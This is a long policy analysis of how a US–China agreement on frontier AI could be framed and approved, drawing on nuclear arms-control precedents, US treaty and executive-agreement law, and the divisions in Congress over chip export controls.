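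For decades, presidents have thus planned around China's ability to retaliate while declining to describe it as part of the relationship. The same could happen in AI. A president might assume that China can build dangerous systems and ask it to restrain its laboratories, but be unwilling to sign a statement that the two countries are equals. This works as long as the two governments only need to adjust to each other. It would work less well for an agreement with other countries, which would want to know in advance who the holders of frontier AI are.

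### The "new type" of relations

In February 2012, before he became China's leader, Xi Jinping visited Washington as vice president and called for a new type of relationship between the two countries. He developed the idea with Barack Obama at Sunnylands, a California estate, in June 2013, and defined it as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and cooperation that benefits both sides. The Chinese phrase refers to relations between *daguo*, literally "big countries". English versions alternated between "great powers" and "major countries", and Beijing came to prefer "major countries", which is more modest.

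Obama's officials were willing to try a "new model of major power relations". They worried about the old pattern in which rising and established powers end up at war, and adopting a phrase that promised to avoid this seemed to require giving up little. In November 2013 Susan Rice, the national security adviser, said that the United States sought to "operationalize" the model, by which she meant managing competition while cooperating where interests overlapped. She did not include China's idea of mutual respect, under which each side would honour the other's "core interests", including Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

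Three days after her speech, China declared an air defence identization zone over much of the East China Sea, including islands that Japan controls. It then began building artificial islands in the South China Sea on a large scale. Both moves raised the question of whether Washington had promised to respect such claims. Japanese officials also disliked the phrase because it seemed to place China alongside the United States and above America's allies. By the end of 2014 American officials had largely stopped using it, although Xi kept repeating it.

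Obama had signed no text, so his officials could drop Xi's formula by using other words. But Beijing could still quote their earlier statements, and Americans remained sensitive to Beijing's vocabulary. When Secretary of State Rex Tillerson repeated the formula almost word for word in Beijing in March 2017, critics in Washington accused him of endorsing China's view of the relationship. That December, the first Trump administration's security strategy described China as a revisionist power.

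The episode suggests that two governments can keep using a shared phrase only while neither has to say what it means. Trump and Xi's "constructive relationship of strategic stability" also came from Beijing, and the two governments interpret it differently. Trump has used it for longer than critics of the earlier phrase might have expected, perhaps because Beijing has not yet forced him to explain it. In an AI agreement, the governments would have to define a phrase such as "equal security" early, because inspectors and companies would need to know what it allowed.

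### India's bomb without the title

In 1964, India was the country American officials most feared would follow China. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998, but the NPT's cut-off date had already passed, so it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons. India refused and called the distinction discriminatory. An amendment could in theory have moved the date, but it would have needed approval from a majority of the treaty's members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA's board.

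In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that India, "as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording worked around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by avoiding its term "nuclear-weapon state". Under the deal that followed, India would open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspection, but not the other eight or its weapons plants. American companies could then sell India reactors and fuel, which American law had prevented because India did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

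Congress had to approve this twice, first by changing the law and then by accepting the agreement itself.

| Stage | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Bill to permit nuclear trade with India, 2006 | 359–68 | 85–12 |
| Approval of the agreement, 2008 | 298–117 | 86–13 |

Between the two stages, India negotiated its inspections with the IAEA, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its ban on nuclear exports to India. Opponents in Congress, such as Representative Edward Markey, argued that the deal rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT. They also pointed out that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. Congress addressed some of these objections by attaching conditions and requiring reports. Under the 2006 law, another Indian nuclear test would generally end the trade.

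According to Leonard Weiss's *India and the NPT*, the United States and the suppliers' group had formally resigned themselves to India's arsenal, but still no one was treating India as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Analysts had been using an in-between category for some time. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, for example, discusses "de facto" nuclear-weapon states and how to persuade them to disarm.

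China's position is almost the opposite of India's. It has the NPT's highest status, on which Washington never voted separately, but it cannot freely buy the most advanced American technology. Congress can evidently grant the benefits of a status without the title, and by large majorities, but it did so for India, a democracy that many members saw as a future counterweight to China. Supporters of an AI agreement could use the same method for a friendly country that missed the cut-off, such as Britain or Japan. A bill that relaxed chip controls on Beijing would be unlikely to win the same majorities.

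### Whether AI fits the nuclear cases

Congress would have a different incentive in AI from the one it had in the nuclear cases. Jackson could present equality as a demand because the Soviet Union had more launchers. In AI, the United States has more computing power, so an equal ceiling would satisfy his amendment but end the American lead. A Chinese official could use Jackson's argument to ask for a treaty that did not hold China to a lower level than the United States. American critics would then have to argue against equal limits or find another measure by which the United States was behind.

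The hardware behind AI could be counted, much as missiles were, although it is often said that AI cannot be. The SALT negotiators chose to count launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Large data centres are also conspicuous, and inspectors could count the chips inside, but they would have much more trouble finding out what the chips had been used for. Launcher counts were a poor guide to destructive power as well. American strategic warheads increased by thousands during the 1970s because the Interim Agreement did not stop engineers from fitting more of them to each missile. Better algorithms could similarly get more capability from a fixed number of chips.

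Deciding whose chips to count might be as hard as counting them. In 1972 Washington refused Moscow's demand that British and French submarines count against the American total. Beijing could make a similar demand about data centres that American companies run in Europe or the Gulf. If Washington refused again, China could object that American companies were able to train abroad the models they had promised not to train at home. If Washington agreed, capacity in allied countries would count against the American total, even though those countries had no vote on the limits.

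The date rule is harder to transfer to AI. Other governments can detect a nuclear explosion publicly, and a state that has carried one out keeps the knowledge of how to build a bomb. A training run leaves no such evidence, and the capability it demonstrates soon goes out of date. A rule based on a past run above some compute threshold would record who was using the most compute at the time. It could miss efficient models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and protect the status of a country whose companies had since fallen far behind.

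Drafters could instead use a list of models, or scores on agreed tests, but this would reopen the argument over benchmarks. They would also have to define a demonstration. The NPT recognized a state as nuclear-armed only if it had exploded a device, so South Africa, which built several but never tested one, joined as a state without nuclear weapons after giving them up. A laboratory may likewise have a powerful model that it has not released. A rule limited to public models would give its country no credit for that model, but a rule that included secret ones would let governments claim systems that no outsider had seen.

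India also shows how a fixed cut-off date affects countries that arrive late. It held its first nuclear test a little over seven years after the cut-off, then waited another 34 years for a partial exception. In AI, latecomers would appear much sooner, because a method that only two countries have mastered can reach several others within a year or two. A cut-off date would fix the list of holders, but more countries could still become able to build the systems. The agreement would then depend on persuading these newcomers, some of them American allies, to stop.

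Private ownership causes a different difficulty. When Nixon promised to dig no new silos, he was speaking about work that his own armed forces had ordered, whereas the leading AI models belong to companies rather than the American government. It may also be unclear which country a company's achievement belongs to. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent. If it trained a model partly on chips in a third country, a rule about "a state that has trained" such a model could refer to any of at least three countries.

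To keep a promise about training runs, an American president would need legal power over companies that could lobby against the limits and challenge them in court. Xi has more direct ways of controlling Chinese companies, though he too would have to find out what they were doing. American negotiators may therefore be wary of identical duties, since the same clause could be easier to enforce in one country than the other. Chinese negotiators may also be wary, because a promise that depends on American courts is less certain than one about missiles.

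The NPT is of limited help as a precedent here. Its inspection duties cover civilian nuclear material regardless of who owns it, so private ownership is no obstacle in principle. But the treaty imposes those duties only on states without nuclear weapons and does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their plants. A nonproliferation-style agreement that sent Chinese inspectors into American data centres would therefore require much more of the countries that hold frontier AI than the NPT requires of the nuclear powers.

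The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States, is a precedent for inspecting private AI companies. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997, partly because they did not want to lose customers if the United States stayed out, since members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the convention. AI companies would have a similar reason to accept inspection if the members of an AI agreement bought AI services only from companies that allowed it.

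## The legal forms recognition could take

The United States took two steps to let international inspectors into its chemical plants. In 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. In 1998 Congress passed a law that opened private plants to the inspectors and let officials seek a warrant if an owner refused. An AI agreement that sent Chinese inspectors into American data centres would probably need both steps, but one that only set up an emergency telephone line would need neither.

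An American president can make a promise to China in four ways. One creates no legal obligation. The other three are equally binding under international law, so Beijing could hold the United States to an agreement whether or not the Senate had voted on it. These three differ in who must approve them at home, and so in how much a president can safely offer.

### Four ways to make a promise

The best-known route is a treaty under Article II of the Constitution. The president signs a text and sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings. Consent requires two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. The Senate may attach conditions, such as requiring the president to certify every year that China is complying. The president then decides whether to ratify.

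In a treaty, a president could offer China anything from a neutral date rule to an equal vote on a council, and could put equality in the preamble. But American courts often will not enforce a treaty against private companies until Congress has passed a law to carry it out, so the House would probably have to vote as well. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not enforceable as American law. If Washington and Beijing used a council to tighten a limit on training runs, an American laboratory could likewise argue that the new limit was unenforceable, unless Congress had told a regulator to apply it.

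A congressional–executive agreement needs a simple majority in each house, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress can authorise the president in advance or approve a finished text, as it did for the 1972 missile freeze. Such an agreement can give China as much recognition as a treaty. It may also suit compute caps better, because one bill can approve the agreement and give regulators power over AI companies.

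Presidents sometimes base international agreements on laws that do not mention such agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the State Department cites statutes more than any other source of authority. The department relied partly on a law that only provided the money for one agreement with Canada about flood risks on the Columbia River. A president might similarly argue that the power to license chip exports includes the power to promise chips to China. Congress could prevent this by stating in the export laws that they do not authorise international agreements.

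The president can also make a binding agreement without any vote, using only the powers the Constitution gives the office. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements when they settle financial claims, but has said little about how far the power extends. Recent administrations have used it for several agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine. Earlier presidents did not seek the Senate's consent for the 1963 hotline with Moscow or the 1971 agreement to warn each other of nuclear accidents. A president could make the AI incident channel a binding commitment in the same way.

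The Supreme Court has held that the president alone may recognise foreign states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* explains. This power covers questions such as whether Beijing or Taipei is the government of China, which Jimmy Carter settled in 1979. But nobody has established that it lets a president give the Chinese government a vote over which AI models American companies may train.

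A political commitment is the easiest to make. It can be a joint statement, an unsigned plan or a remark in a meeting, and it requires no vote because it creates no legal duty. A president could use one to call China an equal, or to promise that no American company would exceed a training limit. The companies could ignore that promise unless an existing law let the president stop them.

### What Congress gets to see

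In 1972 Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act because members worried that presidents were making agreements without involving or even telling them. Congress extended it to some non-binding commitments in 2022. Every month, the secretary of state must send the leaders of both parties in Congress and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of agreements the government concluded the month before, and explain the legal authority for each. Reporting matters less for an Article II treaty, since senators must have the text to vote on it.

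A non-binding commitment qualifies for disclosure to Congress if it could significantly affect American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this right to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was holding people removed from the United States, and the secretary of state then handed over the text. A single opponent in one of these positions could do the same with an AI commitment to China. The State Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), apply to every agency that negotiates agreements, so the Treasury could not avoid disclosure by running the talks itself.

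But the act has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it exempts non-binding commitments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. But the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI, so it does not seem to treat all commitments on that subject as exempt. Second, officials must write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no explicit requirement to write down non-binding ones. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which has no published text, may fall into this second gap.

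The September arrangement is easier to classify because each government published a statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and neither statement contains the language of legal obligation. The two governments seem to have made a political commitment, but it is important enough that Congress should receive any agreed text.

The State Department does not always report on time. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made seven recommendations to the department, including more timely and complete reports. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security law website, has sued over late and missing texts, and in August a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The ruling is unusual because judges often dismiss foreign policy cases after finding that the plaintiff has suffered no injury. But it covers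 only the right to information, so it would not help anyone who wanted a court to strike down the agreement.

### Whether a compute cap limits armaments

A statute that dates back to the 1961 law creating an American arms control agency narrows the president's choice of form. Under *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, no action taken under that law "or any other Act" may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without an Article II treaty or new legislation. Because legislation is enough, the statute does not guarantee senators the two-thirds vote that a treaty requires.

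A senator who wanted a vote on a compute cap could cite Trump's own view that AI could reshape the balance of power. If Trump is right, a limit on the best models Americans may build is militarily significant almost by definition. The cap would bind companies that sell AI to the Pentagon and, without a military exemption, would also cover any model the Pentagon trained for itself. Presidents have treated even limits on testing as a matter for the Senate. The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests went through the Article II process even though it left every existing warhead in place.

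A White House lawyer would answer that those were weapons tests. A model that writes software and reads X-rays is not an armament, even if soldiers use it. The Commerce Department controls advanced chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department keeps a separate list for weapons. Most frontier models also belong to companies, and the statute concerns the armaments of the United States. If everything that strengthened the armed forces counted as an armament, an agreement about steel or fuel would also need a vote.

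The senator's argument is stronger if a cap applies to the government's own training runs, as in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, while the lawyer's is stronger if it covers only civilian companies. But negotiators would struggle to exempt the armed forces, because each government would suspect the other of moving its forbidden runs to a military laboratory. A requirement to review models before release would probably fall outside the statute if it did not restrict what the Pentagon could use, and a duty to report incidents would clearly fall outside it.

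A president without the votes in Congress could try to avoid the statute. A political commitment does not legally "obligate" the United States, so the same cap in non-binding form would arguably fall outside it. The prohibition applies to actions taken under an act of Congress, so a president who relied only on the Constitution could claim to be exempt. Congress would object, but it might be hard to find anyone with standing to sue. The statute was meant to involve Congress, yet it gives a president who expects to lose a vote a reason to choose the weakest form.

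### The ban on science talks with China

Congress has also tried to stop part of the White House from dealing with China on technology. In April 2011 it barred NASA and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, from spending money on bilateral activities with China. People call the ban the Wolf amendment, after Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for both budgets.

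Three weeks later John Holdren, who ran the science office under Barack Obama, met China's science minister to discuss innovation policy. He also spoke at a larger economic dialogue, and his office hosted a dinner for Chinese officials. The office put the total cost at about $3,500, including staff time.

The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) concluded that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to diplomacy. It argued that the president alone decides when to negotiate, about what and through whom, and that Congress cannot use a budget condition to exclude the president's chosen negotiator. It applied the same reasoning to the preparations, the dinner and even small gifts. Under the opinion, Congress may still refuse to fund the work of carrying out an agreement, unless that work is itself diplomacy, and may change the agreement's effect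 in American law. For example, Congress could decline to pay for a conference on how American businesses might meet energy efficiency targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China.

GAO found in October 2011 that the office had violated both the ban and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told a House subcommittee that GAO does not judge whether statutes are constitutional and applies them as written unless a court has ruled otherwise. GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the ban. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the science office disputed Congress's power to impose the ban and never denied doing what it prohibited.

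Holdren continued his meetings, but Congress still controlled his budget. Physics Today reported that the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill giving his office $3 million, less than half of the $6.6 million it had received the year before. Wolf's subcommittee complained of the office's "disregard" for the ban.

Congress kept the ban as section 526 of its spending law for fiscal year 2026, with the central prohibition almost unchanged. Under an exception the ban now has, NASA or the science office may go ahead with an activity if it consults the FBI and makes two certifications. It must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of passing technology or information with security or economic implications to China, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked to human rights violations. The office must also give the appropriations committees and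 the FBI 30 days' notice, with the agenda and the main participants. The package containing the law passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Members were voting on whole departments' budgets, so these majorities show only that the ban was not controversial enough to hold up the funding.

The exception is poorly suited to AI safety talks. Any useful comparison of how the two countries test frontier models would reveal some information with security implications. An incident channel could not work if it required 30 days' notice. Michael Kratsios, who now heads the science office, would therefore have to stay out of much of this work or rely on the 2011 opinion.

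The ban does not name the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks, according to four sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The article does not suggest that the ban was the reason, and his existing role running trade negotiations with China is enough to explain the choice. Section 526 also does not mention the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, although the same law funds the department. A hostile Congress could add the centre to the ban with a few words. If the Justice Department is right, that would not stop a president from sending the centre's experts to negotiate, but it could stop them from running a joint testing programme afterwards.

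### How the Iran deal fared

Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran is the clearest example of a political commitment made against the wishes of Congress. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" any deal Congress had not approved, and that future Congresses could change its terms. The senators assumed that Obama would make a binding executive agreement. The final text had even less legal force, and the State Department later told a Republican congressman that nobody had signed it.

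Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act that May, with only one vote against it in the Senate. Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* explains that the president must send Congress any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme within five days, whether or not it is legally binding. Congress normally has 30 days to review it, during which the president may not lift statutory sanctions. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, those sanctions stay in place.

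The word "enacts" meant that Obama could veto a resolution of disapproval, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. In September 2015 the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal, and 58 senators voted to end debate on disapproving it, two short of the number needed. Obama therefore carried out a major agreement that majorities in both houses opposed. He would have needed 67 senators in favour under Article II, but only 34 to sustain a veto under the review law. He didn't have to use the veto because 42 senators blocked the vote.

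The victory lasted less than three years. Iran shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and inspectors verified its compliance. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions without needing a vote in Congress. Iran later enriched uranium to much higher levels than the deal had allowed.

Chinese negotiators could learn from Iran, which took steps that were hard to reverse in return for relief that Washington could cancel in a day. They might therefore ask for benefits China could keep, such as delivered chips, before accepting limits on its laboratories. American critics would dislike those concessions most.

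Trump's agreement with Iran tested the review law again in 2026. He signed a non-binding memorandum on 17 June to end a war between the two countries, and sent Congress the text the next day. He had earlier said, "Send it to Congress, please" (Misztal, 2026, *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable*). But the Treasury paused some sanctions on 22 June, long before the 30-day review period ended (Small Wars Journal). Vice President JD Vance said he was "quite confident" that temporary relief did not need congressional approval (FDD Action, 2026). Vance cited a Justice Department opinion that the administration had not published.

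Misztal and Just Security agreed that the law applied, but Misztal wanted Congress to insist on its review, while Just Security called for Congress to repeal the law because a delay could wreck the peace. By late July the United States was striking Iran again, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the memorandum did not last long enough to show whether Congress would eventually have enforced its rights.

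The review law covers only Iran. Congress could pass a similar law for AI agreements with China, but it would need something to withhold while it reviewed them. With Iran, it could withhold relief from sanctions it had imposed itself. The chip controls are mostly Commerce Department regulations, which the administration can relax without Congress, as it did for the H200. To have the same leverage over an AI deal, Congress would first have to put the controls into a statute, probably over a veto.

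### How a later president could leave

An Article II treaty is also easier to leave than to join. The first modern test of the power to leave a treaty came after Carter announced in 1978 that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed their consent, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he did. The treaty ended, and George W. Bush later withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking Congress.

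Congress has since tried to make leaving harder. It required the first Trump administration to give 120 days' notice before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over its members, but the administration did not wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes the Justice Department's 2020 opinion that the president has exclusive power over withdrawal. Congress nonetheless passed a law in 2023 that bars the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Senators could demand the same protection for an AI treaty, but neither they nor Beijing could be sure that a court would enforce it.

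Approval by Congress would still make an AI agreement harder to undo. If Congress passed a law limiting training by American companies, the law would remain in force until Congress repealed it, even if the president left the agreement, though a president who opposed the law could enforce it weakly. Congress could also reverse itself, because when a treaty and a statute conflict, courts apply the later one. A new law can therefore override an older treaty in American courts, but the United States remains bound by the treaty under international law.

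A president can declare that China is America's equal in AI, the strongest act of recognition, without a vote in Congress. But rules requiring an American company to get a Chinese inspector's approval for a training run would almost certainly need an act of Congress, even if they never mentioned equality.

| Form | Votes needed | Durability | Recognition it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, and usually a law from both houses to bind companies | High, though a president can probably withdraw after giving notice | Holder status, equal limits and equal votes, with legal force |
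| Congressional–executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Fairly high, because the law stays until Congress repeals it, even if a president withdraws | The same as a treaty, with less ceremony |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | Low, because a later president can leave under its terms and Congress can withhold money | China as main counterpart, with equal duties that officials can carry out themselves, such as incident alerts |
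| Political commitment | None | Lowest, because a president can drop it at any time | A declaration of equality, or equal promises without legal force |

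## How Congress would divide

Any agreement that binds American AI companies would need votes in Congress. Hardly anyone there speaks well of the Chinese government, so speeches are a poor guide to how members would vote. China hawks, politicians who would rather constrain China than accommodate it, are easier to identify by which restrictions they have sponsored or voted for, and by whether they held out when American companies or the White House objected. By this test most of Congress is hawkish about chips. But some of the same members have asked Trump to negotiate with Xi about AI safety, so a member's record on chips is not enough to predict their vote on an agreement.

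### What members have done about China

In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 that October. Nvidia lobbied against the measure, White House officials opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December, as Trump announced the H200 sales. The Commerce Department's January rule kept a weaker form of the requirement by making exporters certify that a sale to China will not delay an American order. The hawks had enough votes to pass a restriction, but they did not insist on it when the president resisted.

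Resolutions are easier to support because they bind nobody. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) describes one that Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced that November with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and others. The resolution endorses American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and restrictions on the chips needed to build frontier models. Senators from both parties evidently share this vocabulary with Trump's officials. If the sponsors meant every word, they could not accept China as a holder of frontier AI on any terms, but senators often sign resolutions without considering what a later treaty would require.

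Three bills that advanced in 2026 are a better test, because they would cost American companies sales and limit what Trump can offer Beijing. Cotton's Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include a mechanism that reports their location. Exporters would also have to tell the government if chips had been diverted or tampered with. The MATCH Act, from Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts with Chuck Schumer and others, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese manufacturers. The AI OVERWATCH Act, whose main Senate champion is Banks, would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January would also let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it can with arms sales.

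In July, members moved to attach three such measures to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, and the Chinese government objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that leaders expected to release the final package within days. Both houses still have to pass it.

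| Measure | Leading sponsors | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | American buyers get first call on advanced chips | In the Senate's defence bill in 2025, dropped from the final text |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton (R) | Chips report their location | 42–0 in House committee, expected in the 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R), Schumer (D), Risch (R), Kim (D) | Allies must match American controls on equipment | Expected in the 2027 defence bill |
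| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (R), Banks (R) | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months | 42–2 in House committee, expected in the 2027 defence bill |
| Hawley's decoupling bill | Hawley (R) | No AI trade, joint research or investment with China | No sign of progress since January 2025 |

The industry fought these three bills as hard as it had fought GAIN AI. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes a September letter in which trade groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google warned that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would do harm. But Nvidia had lost much of its influence by December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the new push to a national security scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive,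 who was due before Scott's committee on the day Scott approved the bills. It is hard to know whether Congress has become more hawkish since 2025 or the main lobbyist on the other side has weakened.

Trump could veto the chip measures only by vetoing the whole defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. When he vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him. If the chip measures become law this month, he could not promise Blackwell chips to Xi before about the middle of 2028 unless Congress changed the law. Congress could withhold that change while it examined an AI agreement.

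Still, the OVERWATCH ban is milder than its supporters' language. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, and the government would keep reviewing H200 sales case by case. Congress would thus write something like the old sliding scale into law. Most members have supported keeping a lead, but far fewer have supported a complete cut-off.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has proposed cutting off AI ties with China completely. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025 amid alarm in Washington over the Chinese company DeepSeek, would ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research with Chinese universities and companies. The bill would probably outlaw an agreement that let Chinese inspectors examine American models, because an inspector who learned how a model worked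 might count as receiving AI technology. It had no co-sponsors when he introduced it and does not seem to have left committee.

Hawley takes the dangers of AI seriously. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make companies submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. A senator can fear what American companies are building and still want nothing to do with Chinese ones. Worry about AI therefore may not lead legislators to support negotiating with Beijing, though advocates of an agreement sometimes assume it will.

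Members of both parties supported keeping the US lead in AI at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. The hearing's title included the phrase "American Dominance". Scott said the country could not let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge in AI, and Banks called beating China in AI the contest that mattered most for America's future. Banks argued that the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and have the military advantage, which is close to the reasoning in the White House's Action Plan. Someone who believes this would see an equal ceiling on compute as giving up those advantages. But the senators were talking about which country leads, and an agreement on testing or emergency alerts would not decide that.

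Republicans have also begun to worry about Chinese models inside the United States. On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, two House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. They warned that Beijing is using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology, and that this threatens American economic and national security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story. American firms are increasingly using these models because they can cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools and perform nearly as well.

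The two chairs also asked Trump to support American open-weight alternatives by giving their developers access to federal computing resources and telling agencies to use the models. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage, were Chinese.

This complicates Mallaby's proposal that both governments ban open weights. Garbarino and Moolenaar would presumably welcome the withdrawal of Chinese models from the American market, but the same ban would outlaw the American open models they want to build up. Both men will lose their chairmanships in January, when Democrats take the House. Their report will still be useful to any Republican who wants to argue that China has already gained too much influence through AI.

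### The members who want an agreement

During the week of Xi's visit in September 2026, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, whose signers included Warren, Maria Cantwell of Washington State and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes the subjects they proposed: standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and technology to verify that each side is complying.

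The senators went further and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, to keep it from helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harm, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports. They compared the task to arms talks with the Soviet Union, which produced agreements that each side could check. They admitted they were unsure how consistently China applies its own testing rules, and they did not want talks with Beijing to delay safeguards at home.

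The pause comes closer to treating China as an equal than anything else members of Congress have asked for, because both countries would stop under the same rule. It would also roughly freeze the American lead, as would the much stricter draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The senators asked Trump only to consider a pause, so a signatory could still vote against a particular one later. They also described international cooperation as a way to protect "American safety and leadership in AI", so they do not seem to think that a deal means giving up the lead.

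A group of 29 House Democrats had sent a more limited request to Rubio and Bessent on 18 September. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists its aims as shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, talks between American and Chinese AI researchers, and action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties. The talks between researchers are nearly the opposite of Hawley's bill. The letter describes China as an AI power, the weakest form of recognition, by calling it and the United States "the two countries developing the most capable AI systems in the world".

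Almost no Republicans are on this side. One exception is Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who co-chairs the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus with the New York Democrat Tom Suozzi. On 24 September, they and the caucus's working group on AI asked Trump to seek stronger coordination with China on testing and incident reporting (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). The caucus framed the request around American leadership and rule-setting, and also demanded clear consequences when AI-enabled cyberattacks target American infrastructure. A Republican could defend that combination to constituents more easily than a pause.

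James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued two days after the November election that the new Congress would need the dialogue with China to continue. He reasons that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). His argument does not require trusting Beijing or accepting China as an equal, but it does assume that both governments fear the same thing. Both would fear an AI agent that escapes everyone's control, but they would not share a fear of one that the Chinese military has aimed at an American water authority, and many members would think of the second threat first.

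### Wanting a deal and the chip controls as well

On 23 September, the day the 17 senators sent their letter, Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to attack Trump for being too lenient on chip exports. Schumer accused him of being the first president to negotiate away export controls to the Chinese. Warren said that legislation should set the policy, and that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". The White House replied that Trump had imposed the strictest export controls in modern history, and that Democrats had stood by while Joe Biden let critical technology flow abroad. Roll Call reports that the H200 licences had aroused little interest, and that sales to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter.

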